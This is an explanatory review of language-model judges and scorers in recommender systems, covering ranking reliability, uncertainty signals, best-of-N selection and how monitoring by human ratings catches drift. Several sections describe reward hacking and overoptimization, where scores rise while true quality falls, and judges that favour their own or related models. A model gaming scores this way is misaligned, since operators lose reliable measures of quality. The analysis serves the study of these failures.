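Gupta and Kumar also tried to repair the cycles by finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest comparisons. They compared the resulting order of the eight systems with the order from human ratings of coherence. Compared with counting wins, the repair raised tau from 0.57 to 0.64 for Llama but lowered it from 0.71 to 0.64 for GPT-4o-mini. Mistral's ranking barely agreed with the human one under either method, with a tau of 0.07.

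### Prediction sets

The same judges also rated each summary from 1 to 5. Gupta and Kumar turned each rating into a prediction set, a range of scores that should contain the human score at least 90% of the time. For each judge and criterion, the method has four steps:

1. Take a calibration sample of summaries with human scores. Here it was a random half of the 240 summaries, so n = 120.
2. For each one, calculate the absolute difference between the judge's score and the human score.
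3. Sort the differences from smallest to largest and take the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. Here that is the 109th. Call it d.
4. For a new summary, include every score from 1 to 5 that is within d of the judge's score.

If d is 1 and the judge gives a new summary a score of 4, the prediction set is 3, 4 and 5. The 90% guarantee holds if new summaries come from the same source as the calibration sample. It applies on average across all summaries, so the sets may miss the human score more often on difficult ones.

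A narrow set means that the judge's score says a lot about the human score, while a set of five values says nothing. These were the average sizes:

| Criterion | Llama | Qwen | Mistral | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 2.82 | 2.99 | 3.06 | 3.17 |
| Coherence | 3.04 | 3.62 | 4.47 | 4.51 |
| Factual consistency | 4.97 | 4.48 | 4.98 | 4.76 |
| Fluency | 4.93 | 4.76 | 4.99 | 4.99 |

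Gupta and Kumar conclude that reliability depends more on the criterion than on the judge. The table mostly supports this, although the judges differed considerably on coherence. But the average cycle rate varied more across judges (1.6% to 3.5%) than across criteria (2.1% to 2.9%), so by that measure the choice of judge mattered more.

A wide set doesn't necessarily mean a bad ranking either. If a judge scored every summary exactly two points too low, its sets would be wide but its order would be perfect. Reranking by the judge's scores, alone or added to predicted engagement, would still work well, since subtracting the same amount from every item doesn't change the order.

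Gupta and Kumar also suggest using the width to decide which individual scores to trust and which to send to human raters. This is difficult because d is the same for every summary under a given judge and criterion, so the width depends only on the score. When d is 1, every summary with a 4 gets a set of three values, whether it was easy or hard to judge, and every summary with a 5 gets a set of two, only because the scale ends at 5.

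The reported correlation between the width of a prediction set and the judge's actual error was 0.58 across all judges and criteria together, but between −0.01 and 0.34 within single criteria. Prediction sets are therefore more useful for finding out which criteria a model can score than for picking out its doubtful scores.

### Warning signs for a single ranking

If a recommender were warned when a language model's ranking is doubtful, it could fall back on a conventional method. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Realistic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Recommender Systems*, tested eight possible warning signals. They used 4,000 cases covering news, books, films and local businesses, each with 20 candidates, one of which the user had chosen or liked. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B ranked the candidates, and a ranking counted as an error if the chosen or liked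 one was not in the top ten. A random order would make this error half the time.

The best uncertainty signal for Llama came from a separate prompt that asked for a single candidate by letter. It was the total probability that the model gave to letters outside the top ten of its own ranking. If the top ten had 70% of the probability, the uncertainty would be 0.3. The signal's AUC for telling errors from correct rankings was 0.628. Llama made errors in 39% of cases, and discarding the 20% of rankings with the highest uncertainty reduced this to 35.5%.

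On Qwen, the same signal had an AUC of 0.447, slightly worse than chance. The best signal on Qwen was the spread of the letter probabilities after averaging them over five orders of the candidates, and its AUC was only 0.559. So even the best signals were weak, and an operator can't assume that a signal that works on one model will work on another.

Another signal, and a popular one, is how much the model's answers agree when it ranks the same list five times. Its AUC was only 0.533 on Llama and 0.381 on Qwen. Qwen's answers tended to agree more when the ranking was wrong.

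Position bias may explain this. About 49% of Qwen's rankings repeated the order of the candidates in the prompt. Llama followed that order or its exact reverse in 46% of its rankings, mostly the reverse. A model that copies the list can give the same answer five times without using the user's history. Shuffling the candidates reveals this, but repeating the prompt doesn't, because the order stays the same. Averaging the letter probabilities over several orders raised the AUC of Llama's best signal on Qwen by 0.19, to about 0.64.

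Shorter prompts reduced the copying in some cases. When Wu and colleagues cut book readers' histories to the most recent item, the share of Llama's rankings that followed or reversed the prompt's order fell from 30% to 7%. For Qwen's rankings of local businesses, removing the review summaries lowered the share from 47% to 10%. Adding information about users and items can therefore make a ranking worse if the longer prompt leads the model to return the list in its original order.

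The signals also differ in computing time. Repeating all 45,163 Llama rankings took about 122 hours, while the single-letter prompt took 8 hours and gave a better signal. A system can detect a copied list without another model run by comparing the ranking with the order in the prompt. On Llama, copied or reversed lists had error rates of 46 to 51%, about the same as a random order, so a system would lose little by discarding them.

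## Choosing the top item by an imperfect score

Even a perfectly consistent scorer can put the wrong item first, because some items reach the top by being overrated. When a model picks one of 30 fixed candidates, these errors lose part of the possible improvement, but its pick is usually still better than a random one. The risk grows when the pool is much larger, when an operator tunes prompts against the scores, or when a recommender learns from them.

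### Agreement within one candidate set

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tests how well a language model picks the best of several answers to the same prompt. The study uses chatbot answers, but choosing the top recommendation from a candidate set has the same form. Landesberg took 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four answers to each. Three answers came from Llama-3.3-70B and one from the larger Llama-405B. GPT-5 scored each answer on its own, on a scale from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with stored reference scores.

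Across all 20,000 answers, the correlation was 0.47, which many teams would accept. Among answers to the same prompt, it was only 0.27. GPT-5 picked the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, where guessing would give about 25%. Landesberg's main measure is recovery, the share of the possible gain over random choice that the model achieves:

recovery = (quality of the model's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best answers − quality of random picks)

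GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%.

The two correlations differ because some prompts get good answers from every chatbot and others get poor ones. These differences between prompts made up 81% of the variation in the reference scores. A model that detects them will produce scores that correlate with the reference scores overall, but detecting them doesn't help it choose among answers to one prompt.

A reranker has the same problem, since it only compares posts in one user's candidate set. Suppose one user's candidates are three gardening posts, which people rate 0, 1 and 2 for hostility, and another's are three political posts, which people rate 6, 7 and 8. A model that gives every gardening post a 1 and every political post a 7 has a correlation of 0.96 with people's ratings across the six posts. But it gives each user's three posts the same score, so it can't rank them. The rho of 0.75 that Jia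 and colleagues reported for hostility is more informative than the correlation in this example, because all their posts were political.

Easy cases can also make a scorer look better than it is. When Landesberg included a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the other four apart. An operator who tests a scorer on a mix of spam and ordinary posts could similarly overestimate how well it reranks if filters remove the spam before reranking.

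The reference scores are a weakness of the study. Landesberg took them as given from an earlier evaluation project. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes a very similar set of Arena prompts and answers, with reference scores from GPT-5. The scores in the newer study therefore probably come from a model too, and recovery may measure agreement with that model rather than with people.

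### Ties and direct comparisons

Part of the problem was that GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt tied, compared with 16% in the reference. The highest score was almost never unique, which left the final choice largely to chance.

Asking for a direct comparison helped when there were only two answers. On 7,000 pairs, it cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. (The pairs included 500 easy ones, which inflate the recovery figures.)

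With four answers, the evidence is mixed. In an exploratory analysis of 3,741 prompts, combining the available comparisons raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%. But a stricter test that compared every pair had lower recovery than separate scores did (12.3% against 26.2% for GPT-4.1-mini, and 68.6% against 79.8% for GPT-5). The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. This test covered only 100 prompts for one model and 40 for the other, and GPT-5's 79.8% is far above its 21.0% in the main study, so recovery seems to depend heavily on the set-up. An operator would have to test pairwise scoring on lists of realistic length before relying on it.

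### What the winner is worth

A short calculation shows how much an imperfect score costs. Let T be an item's true value and S its score, both measured in standard deviations from the average. Suppose T and S are jointly normal, meaning that both follow bell curves and a straight line describes the relation between them. If their correlation is r, then

T = r × S + e

where e is the part of the true value that the score doesn't capture. It averages zero and is independent of S. Picking the item with the highest score therefore tells us nothing about e, which still averages zero for the winner. If m(N) is the expected highest value among N draws from a standard normal distribution, the winner has an expected score of m(N) and an expected true value of r × m(N).

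For r = 0.6, the results are:

| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 1.23 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 | 1.30 |

Under these assumptions, choosing from more candidates always raises the winner's expected true value, even though that value falls further short of the winner's score.

An operator could close the gap by multiplying every score by 0.6. The scores would then be calibrated predictions of value, but the same item would still rank first. Landesberg found much the same in practice. Recalibrating five models' scores without changing their order raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average, while recovery fell by only 0.3 percentage points.

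The calculation also predicts recovery. A random pick has an expected value of 0, a perfect pick has m(N), and the model's pick has r × m(N), so recovery should equal r, the correlation within a candidate set. Landesberg's comparison of five models on a shared sample of 500 prompts fits this well:

| Model | Correlation across all answers | Correlation within a prompt | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
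| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

In every row of the table, recovery is within six percentage points of the correlation within a prompt, while the correlation across all answers is 11 to 23 points higher than recovery. An operator can therefore have people rate several candidates from the same user's set to estimate how much of the possible gain a scorer will achieve. A better model may also solve much of the problem, since GPT-5.2 recovered more than two thirds of the gain. All five models are older than the leading ones of late 2026.

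### When choosing from more items makes things worse

The true value of the winner can fall as the pool grows if the errors are not normally distributed, for example if they include rare but very large ones. Suppose one item in 1,000 contains text that makes the model score it above every ordinary item, although its true value is average. If the pool contains such an item, that item wins. Otherwise the table above still applies.

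| Candidates | Chance of such an item in the pool | True value without such items | True value with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3% | 1.23 | 1.19 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.50 | 1.36 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.94 | 0.72 |
| 10,000 | more than 99.9% | 2.31 | 0.00 |

The scoring flaw barely matters with 30 candidates. As the number of candidates grows, the true value of the top-scored item peaks somewhere between 100 and 200 candidates, then falls to that of a random pick. A test on a few hundred items could easily miss the flaw, because it would probably include none of the affected items.

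Errors are heavy-tailed if the probability of very large ones shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) explains that when the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is large, it is usually because one of them is extreme, not because both are fairly large. If only the errors are heavy-tailed, an extremely high score is more likely to come from an extreme error than from extreme quality.

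The true value can also fall without any rare errors, if the feature that earns a high score is good only in moderation. Suppose a model scores posts by their amount of detail, x, and their true value is x − x²/4, so that detail helps up to a point and then makes a post tedious. If x follows a standard normal distribution, the score has a correlation of 0.94 with the true value. The top-scoring post of 4 typically scores about 1.03, which corresponds to a true value of 0.76. The top of 30 typically scores about 2.04, with a true value of 1.00, but the top of 1,000 scores about 3.24, with a true value of only 0.62. Length may have this effect on real scorers, since Landesberg and Narayan say that language models often favour longer answers regardless of quality.

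### The measured curve

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using reward models, which learn from comparisons between answers to predict which one people would prefer. Having people rate thousands of selected answers would have been very expensive, so the researchers used one fixed reward model, the "gold" model, in place of human raters. They trained other reward models on its labels, selected answers by those models' scores, and then scored the selected answers with the gold model.

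To compare different amounts of selection, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It measures how far the distribution of selected answers is from that of unselected ones, here in units called nats. For picking the best of N, the usual formula is

K = ln N − (N − 1)/N

Picking 1 of 30 gives 3.40 − 0.97, or about 2.4 nats. Picking 1 of 1,000 gives 5.9 nats. With d as the square root of K, the researchers fitted this curve to the gold score under best-of-n selection:

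gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here α describes how quickly selection helps at first, and β how quickly errors reduce the benefit. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. The α term matches the normal calculation above, because m(N) is about 1.3 times d for 4 to 1,000 candidates. That calculation has no β term.

For reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model step by step to earn higher scores, they fitted a curve with ln d in place of the second d. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

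The 2022 study didn't establish a clear rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They prove, for normally distributed true values, that the gain from selection cannot exceed

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the true values, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. At 2.4 nats, the limit from K is about 2.2 standard deviations, and a perfect score would gain 2.04 by picking the best of 30. Once K exceeds the term with M, further selection cannot raise the limit, because the data don't contain enough information to support it.

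More data raises this limit very slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 37%. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule by training reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the judgements of a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They then used the reward models to select the best of up to 8,192 answers. The highest gold score each model reached grew roughly with the square root of ln M, as predicted.

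The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or its square root. The evidence that the square root of ln M fits better than ln M is weaker, since the two fitted almost equally well for the smallest model (R² of 0.992 and 0.990). The newer work confirms that limited data caps the benefit of selection, but because its gold standard was again a model, it doesn't show where that benefit peaks for human judgements.

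### One pass and repeated selection

A single reranking of 30 candidates applies fairly little pressure. The 2.4 nats apply to the item in first place, and the pressure on the rest of the list is lower. The pool contains only items that the recommender picked for other reasons, so it is unlikely to include a text with an extreme scoring error. Such an error would affect one list and wouldn't change the next pool.

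Selection before the pool is formed adds to this. If every author tries 30 wordings against the same model and posts the highest-scoring one, a feed that then picks the highest-scoring of 30 posts is in effect choosing from 900 texts, which is 5.8 nats. Repeated revision can go further. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes earlier work in which one model repeatedly judged another's output, and the scores could keep rising while the true quality fell.

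Tuning the scorer's prompt is also a form of selection, even when the operator uses human ratings to choose the best version. Suppose an operator tests 30 prompts on 300 labelled posts, and each prompt has a true accuracy of 80%. Each measured accuracy would have a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. If the prompts' errors were independent, the highest measured accuracy would on average be 2.04 standard errors too high, at 84.7%. In practice the prompts would share many errors, so the exaggeration would be smaller, but the operator would still need fresh ratings to estimate the chosen prompt's true accuracy.

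Training a recommender on a model's scores puts the most optimization pressure on those scores. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring recommendations more likely over many steps and for all users at once. If the model scores an item too high, the recommender can learn to show it to thousands of people.

### Recommenders trained on a model's scores

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, give the clearest account of what can go wrong. They trained a small language model to recommend products from Amazon reviews by generating item codes. The reward was the score of a conventional recommender, which predicts interest from the behaviour of many users. Because the reward was not a language model's rating, the experiment shows what happens when a recommender learns from another model's scores, but not what errors a language model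 would introduce.

The independent measure was the hit rate, the share of users whose actual next item was among the ten recommended. The researchers also counted how many different products ranked first across all users. The table shows results for items coded by their descriptions.

| Training reward | Beauty: products in first place | Beauty: hit rate | Sports: products in first place | Sports: hit rate |
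|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 1,317 | 8.51% | 840 | 4.73% |
| Conventional recommender's score | 837 | 8.43% | 169 | 4.18% |
| Each product's average score only | 32 | 3.18% | 15 | 3.06% |
| Score minus the product's average | 1,830 | 8.13% | 699 | 4.33% |
| The same, divided by its usual spread | 1,915 | 8.18% | 1,652 | 4.64% |
| Matching the user's actual next item | 1,659 | 8.76% | 788 | 4.95% |

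Training on the score narrowed the recommendations in every case, by 36% to 80% across both ways of coding items. The hit rate fell in three of the four set-ups. On Beauty it barely changed, so an operator who monitored only accuracy would have missed that the number of different products ranked first fell by more than a third.

Some products had a high average score across all users, and the language model learned to recommend them too widely. Training on these averages alone produced the most extreme collapse. Subtracting each product's average from its score prevented much or all of the narrowing on both datasets, although it lowered the hit rate slightly on Beauty.

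The conventional recommender was also less accurate than the language model was before training. Its hit rates were lower on both Beauty (6.95%) and Sports (3.81%), so it is not surprising that learning from its scores didn't improve accuracy. But ranking by those scores put 3,407 different Beauty products in first place, so the narrowing came from training on the scores and not simply from ranking by them.

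Rewarding matches with users' actual next items raised the hit rate in all four set-ups. The learning rate also differed in some of these runs, so the reward may not explain the whole improvement. Li and colleagues report that two systems from 2025, MiniOneRec and ReRe, also became less accurate when trained on such scores. In ReRe, the rewards rose while accuracy fell.

Two reports on recommenders trained with language model judges are more encouraging. *S-GRec* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes an advertising system at Tencent. A language model rates how well each ad fits a user's long-term profile, developing interests and current context, and how new it is to the user. Human annotators checked and corrected the model's training labels. A second step learns how much each of these four aspects matters to each user, and the result becomes a reward for a smaller recommender. The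 judge runs only during training, so it doesn't slow the live system.

In an online test, clicks rose significantly and the total value of sales rose by 1.19%. These results are evidence that the judge's scores were useful, because neither figure comes from the judge itself. But the training also rewarded business results directly, and counted the judge's reward only when it agreed with them. The gains therefore don't show whether users found the ads more relevant. An aim that conflicts with revenue, as reducing hostility might, would have little influence under this design.

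*RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a language model judge whose verdicts train a separate reward model. A reward model that learned from whole ranked lists led to better results than one that scored items separately. The hit rate for predicting item tags was 32.60% with lists versus 31.24% with separate scores, and explanation quality was 40.73% versus 37.64%. Both versions used the judge, so the comparison is stronger evidence that the form of the reward matters than that the judge helps.

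Clicks and purchases are useful for checking a judge, but *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) notes that they don't directly reveal user satisfaction. An operator who introduced the judge because clicks were a poor guide therefore can't rely on clicks and purchases alone to check it.

### Human ratings, several scorers and limits

The most direct remedy is to collect human ratings that aren't used to choose the prompt or train the model. Landesberg and Narayan use a small set of trusted ratings to learn how a judge's scores translate into trusted ratings. They then use trusted ratings of fresh examples from each new system to check whether that translation still holds. In their experiment, it held for three of the four new systems, and the check detected that it failed for the fourth, which was designed to give unhelpful answers. The trusted ratings came from GPT-5, but the method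 would work the same way with human ratings.

This check measures the average error, so it can miss errors that cancel out or occur only among the highest scores. For a reranker, people should therefore also rate the items that the scorer put at the top, along with other candidates from the same lists. Netflix also repeats human checks on its LLM judges after launch, according to *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026).

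Human ratings are expensive, so it matters which prompts an operator chooses for rating. In a test on 500 prompts, Landesberg had enough reference labels for a quarter of them. Labeling the prompts whose top two scores were closest achieved only 5% of the largest possible improvement over choosing prompts at random. Asking the model for a range around each score and labeling the prompts with the widest ranges achieved 26%.

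Using several scorers can reduce the errors that lift an item to the top. Suppose three scorers each have a correlation of 0.6 with the true value. If their errors are independent, their average has a correlation of 0.79 with the true value, and the expected true value of the top-scored item among 30 rises from 1.23 to 1.62. If they share many errors, so that their scores correlate at 0.8 with each other, the average has a correlation of only 0.64 with the true value, and the expected true value rises only to 1.32. Language models do share preferences. For example, Pagan and colleagues found a preference for news in models from three companies.

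Landesberg tested a version that needs less compute, averaging five scores from the same model. On the 500 prompts, this cut ties for first place from 99% to 29% and raised accuracy from 48.4% to 51.4%. Repeating the scoring only when the top candidates were close achieved most of this gain with 7.7 model calls per prompt instead of 20. Averaging reduces random variation in the scores, but it doesn't correct a bias that appears every time.

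The third remedy is to limit how far the scores can change the result. In training, the usual method is a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving too far from its starting point. The evidence that it helps is weak. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that the penalty didn't measurably improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. When Li and colleagues made the penalty ten times stronger, the number of products in first place changed by at most about 23. *Catastrophic Goodhart* argues that the penalty doesn't solve the problem when errors are heavy-tailed. In Li and colleagues' experiment, removing the specific error from the reward worked much better than limiting how far the model could move.

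A limit on reranking can cap the effect of any single scoring error. In the design of Bernstein and colleagues, the system multiplies a rating from 1 to 3 by a weight v and adds the result to predicted engagement, so a wrong rating changes an item's total by at most twice the size of v. A listwise prompt has no such cap, so an item with misleading text can move from last place to first. The operator can add a cap by letting each item move only a few places from its original position, but this would also hold back items that deserve to move further.

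## Keeping a deployed judge in line with human ratings

A language model that agrees with people at launch may agree less a year later, because operators update models, new content arrives and people's standards change. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, an August 2026 paper by Netflix staff, describes in detail how the company checks for this. Netflix maintains language models that judge short messages telling members why a title might suit them, such as one that calls a film a funny holiday romance, "much like *My Secret Santa*". The judges rate these messages, not the order of the titles, and Netflix is reporting on its own system. However, a reranker faces the same changes, so much of the method applies to it too.

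### Building the benchmark

Netflix's writing experts define the criteria and write guidelines for human raters. The first benchmark contained about 900 explanations that people had labelled pass or fail, with a written reason for each failure. Experts wrote some examples to contain a known fault, a language model wrote others to be borderline, and the rest came from the system that generates the explanations.

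About 54% of the benchmark examples fail, a far larger share than of the explanations the system generates. This gives the judges enough failures to learn from, but it makes benchmark results a poor guide to live performance. Suppose a judge catches 90% of bad explanations and passes 90% of good ones. On the benchmark, only about 9% of the explanations it rejects would be good. If just 5% of live explanations were bad, 68% of the explanations it rejects would be good.

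Netflix keeps the criteria and the names of its models confidential, so outsiders can't assess whether the criteria capture what makes an explanation helpful.

### Revising the rubric

Netflix tunes one judge for each of three criteria that every explanation must meet. The judge's prompt contains a rubric, which describes the criterion, and only this rubric changes during tuning. Each round has four steps:

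1. The judge labels each example pass or fail and gives a reason.
2. Where the judge and the human rater both chose "fail", a second model, the meta-judge, checks whether their reasons match.
3. Another model receives the wrong labels and the mismatched reasons, and rewrites the rubric.
4. The system scores the new rubric on separate examples and keeps the best version so far.

The reasons matter because the live system later uses them as instructions for rewriting rejected explanations. The score for a rubric is

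3 × specificity + recall + reason agreement

Specificity is the share of bad explanations that the judge rejects, and recall is the share of good ones that it passes. Reason agreement is the share of bad explanations that the judge rejects for the same reason as the human rater. With these weights, a gain of one percentage point in specificity outweighs a loss of almost three in recall. Netflix prefers this trade-off because it can revise or drop a good explanation that the judge rejects, but can't take back a bad one that members have seen.

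Netflix compared this method with a version that used only the wrong labels. Adding the reasons raised specificity more on two of the three criteria but lowered recall on one of those two. On the third, the original rubric was already close to the maximum. The paper reports these results as improvements over the original rubric and doesn't give the tuned judges' rate of agreement with people. It does give the meta-judge's agreement rate, 98.6% on 300 pairs of reasons, but comparing two reasons is easier than judging an explanation.

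### The judge at work

In the live system, the judges must pass an explanation before any member sees it. If a judge rejects a draft, the generator receives the reason and tries again, up to three times. If the last draft fails, Netflix drops the explanation. The system evaluated hundreds of thousands of explanations a week, and over 75% passed within this limit.

Retries also give bad drafts more chances to get through. Suppose the generator can't write a good explanation for a certain title, and the judge catches 90% of bad drafts. A single draft would get through 10% of the time. With four drafts, one would get through 34% of the time if the judge's errors were independent. The problem wouldn't show up in the judge's pass rate, because bad drafts that get through count as passes.

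Netflix tested the explanations for five weeks on tens of millions of members. Viewing of titles that were new to the member rose by 0.2%, and the number of sessions in which people found something to play rose by 0.3%. The comparison group saw no explanations, so the test supports having explanations but doesn't show that the judges improved them.

### The weekly sample

During the test, human raters labelled about 300 explanations each week. The sample covered explanations that passed on the first try, those that passed after revision and those that Netflix dropped, with extra weight on new titles. Including dropped explanations lets raters find good ones that the judge rejected. At least three raters labelled each explanation, and the majority label counted as correct.

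Netflix calculates the same three measures for the judge and for each rater, always against the majority label. The system raises an alert if, on any measure,

judge's score < raters' average − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores

For example, if three raters have specificities of 95%, 90% and 85%, the average is 90% and the standard deviation is 5 points, so the judge's specificity must be at least 80%. If the raters score 95%, 85% and 75%, the limit falls to 65%. Netflix chose a moving limit so that a difficult sample wouldn't count against the judge. But raters also disagree when guidelines are unclear, which also lowers the limit and makes the alarm less sensitive.

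The comparison is strict in another way, because each rater's own vote helps decide the majority. Three raters labelling at random would each match the majority 75% of the time, while a judge doing the same would match it only 50%.

An alert triggers a new round of tuning, and a person must approve the new rubric before it goes live. During the five-week test, the judges stayed within the limit on every measure, including on new titles, so there were no alerts.

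This is only weak evidence that the judges were stable. Suppose 100 of the 300 explanations are bad and the judge's specificity falls from 90% to 85%. The difference between the two weekly figures has a standard error of about 4.7 points, so an operator could hardly tell the 5-point drop from chance. Netflix also designed the system to handle changes over a year or more, and five weeks is too short to test that.

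In the weekly review, the experts also found problems that the agreement scores did not reflect. Some explanations compared two stand-up specials that shared tags but came from very different cultural contexts. Others met every criterion but still read oddly. When such a problem recurs, the experts revise the guidelines and retune the judges. Prediction sets might also help find hard items for human review, although Gupta and Kumar's results suggest they are poor at identifying individual doubtful scores.

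### Which of three things moved?

Agreement can fall because a model update changed the judge, the content changed, or the human standard changed. The weekly sample compares the current judge with the current raters on current content, so one agreement figure can't show which of these caused a drop.

| What changed | Likely effect on weekly agreement | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| The judge model | Falls on old and new titles | Run the judge again on stored explanations with stored human labels |
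| The content | Falls mainly on new titles | Compare new titles with established ones |
| The raters' standard | Falls on old and new titles | Have current raters relabel old explanations without seeing the old labels |
| The guidelines, for raters and judge together | May not change | The same relabelling, plus evidence from members |

Netflix's separate check on new titles can therefore point to a change in content. The stored benchmark requires some extra model runs, but it can distinguish a changed judge from changed raters, which the weekly sample can't.

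A change in the guidelines is the hardest to notice. Netflix uses them both to instruct the raters and to write the first version of each rubric, so one revision affects both the raters and the judges. Their agreement could stay high even as both became worse at identifying what members find helpful.

### Testing recommenders offline

A judge can also help an operator choose between whole recommenders before launch. Researchers usually test a recommender by hiding some of the users' past actions and checking whether it suggests the items they acted on. But users could act only on items that an earlier system had shown them, so this test penalises a recommender for finding good items that users never saw.

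*LLM-as-a-Judge for Reliable and Explainable Offline Evaluation in Top-K Recommendation* (Que, Jin and colleagues, 2026) replaced the hidden actions with a language model's verdicts. The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads descriptions of a user's past items and one recommended item. It gives a reason, then answers 1 for a match or 0 for no match. The prompt tells it to reject the item unless the evidence for a match is clear.

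The researchers used two datasets in which no earlier recommender chose what people rated in the test. In KuaiRec, about 1,400 people gave feedback on every one of about 3,300 videos. In Coat, 290 people each rated 16 randomly chosen coats. The researchers trained conventional recommenders on ordinary, biased data, then ranked the recommenders by the unbiased ratings, by hidden actions and by the judge. The table shows Kendall's tau between the unbiased ranking and each of the other two, over three list lengths.

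| Dataset and measure | Hidden actions | Language model judge |
|---|---|---|
| KuaiRec, recall | 0.21 to 0.29 | 0.43 to 0.71 |
| KuaiRec, nDCG | 0.14 to 0.21 | 0.50 to 0.64 |
| Coat, recall | −0.07 to 0.21 | 0.21 to 0.79 |
| Coat, nDCG | −0.57 to −0.29 | 0.57 to 0.71 |

The average tau over all twelve comparisons was 0.57 for the judge and 0.03 for hidden actions. The judge clearly did better, but the test is small. The paper lists nine recommenders, but nearly all its tau values are multiples of 1/28, which suggests that only eight were compared, since eight recommenders form 28 pairs. With eight recommenders, a tau of 0.57 means that the judge put 22 of the 28 pairs in the right order.

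The judge's scores also contained considerable error. Their correlation with the unbiased scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.88, so the judge accounted for 39% to 77% of the variation. Que and colleagues also report that the judge's average absolute error was lower than that of hidden actions, but they normalised the scores to a 0 to 1 range before measuring it, which can hide a general tendency to accept too many items. An operator therefore shouldn't read the judge's scores as real success rates.

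Three people also checked a sample of the judge's reasons and found that about one in six cited evidence that the user's history didn't support.

All the recommenders in this test learned from user behaviour rather than text, so they were unlikely to share the judge's errors. A reranker based on a language model could easily make the same errors.

### When the ranker and the judge share errors

Evaluation becomes circular when related models both rank items and evaluate the result, because the errors they share look like success. In the YouTube study, for example, GPT-4o-mini both labelled videos and reranked them. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) warned that a model used in both roles would get inflated, possibly perfect, scores.

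The bell-curve model from the previous section shows how this can mislead an operator. Suppose a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.6 with true value. Ranker A's scores also have a correlation of 0.6 with true value, and it shares many of the judge's errors. Ranker B's scores have a correlation of 0.7 with true value, and its errors are independent of the judge's, so its correlation with the judge is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Each ranker picks the item it scores highest out of 30.

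| | Correlation with true value | Correlation with judge | True value of its pick | Judge's score for its pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranker A | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.23 | 1.63 |
| Ranker B | 0.7 | 0.42 | 1.43 | 0.86 |

The judge's scores favour A by a wide margin, although B makes better choices. Rating more items with the same judge would only make the operator more confident that A is better.

Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, looked for this effect in web search. They used 97 queries, with passages that people had rated for relevance. Several language models reranked the passages. For comparison, the researchers built "oracle" rankings by sorting the passages by their human ratings, then made worse versions by swapping some of the best passages with the worst. These are some of the nDCG scores for the 2019 queries:

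| Ranking | Score from human labels | Score from Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted by human labels | 0.892 | 0.864 |
| The same, with one good and one bad passage swapped | 0.824 | 0.827 |
| Reranked by Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Reranked by RankT5 | 0.731 | 0.916 |
| Keyword search only | 0.506 | 0.712 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro scored every language model reranker above the ranking built from human labels. Across all the rankings, tau between Gemini's order and the human order was only 0.08 for the 2019 queries and 0.14 for the 2020 queries.

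The design probably exaggerates the reversal. The same human labels were used to create the oracle rankings and then to score them, so any mistakes in the labels raised these rankings' scores. A second group of people would probably also have scored them lower. The experiment can't show how much of the reversal comes from this and how much from errors that the rerankers share with Gemini.

Comparing the rerankers only with each other avoids the problem. On the 2020 queries, the Gemini reranker ranked third of seven by human labels, but all three larger Gemini judges ranked it first. This is consistent with the judges preferring related models, but the evidence is weak because the rerankers' scores from human labels were close together.

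Balog and colleagues found no preference for machine-written text. Gemini 1.5 Pro's relevance labels didn't rise when Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote the passages. The experiments described earlier that showed such a preference measured judgments of quality or choices rather than relevance to a query, which may explain the difference.

In a later study, *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) found clearer evidence of favouritism. They turned eight rerankers into judges and had each one evaluate all eight. Each judge tended to give its own ranking the highest score and to favour other models from its family.

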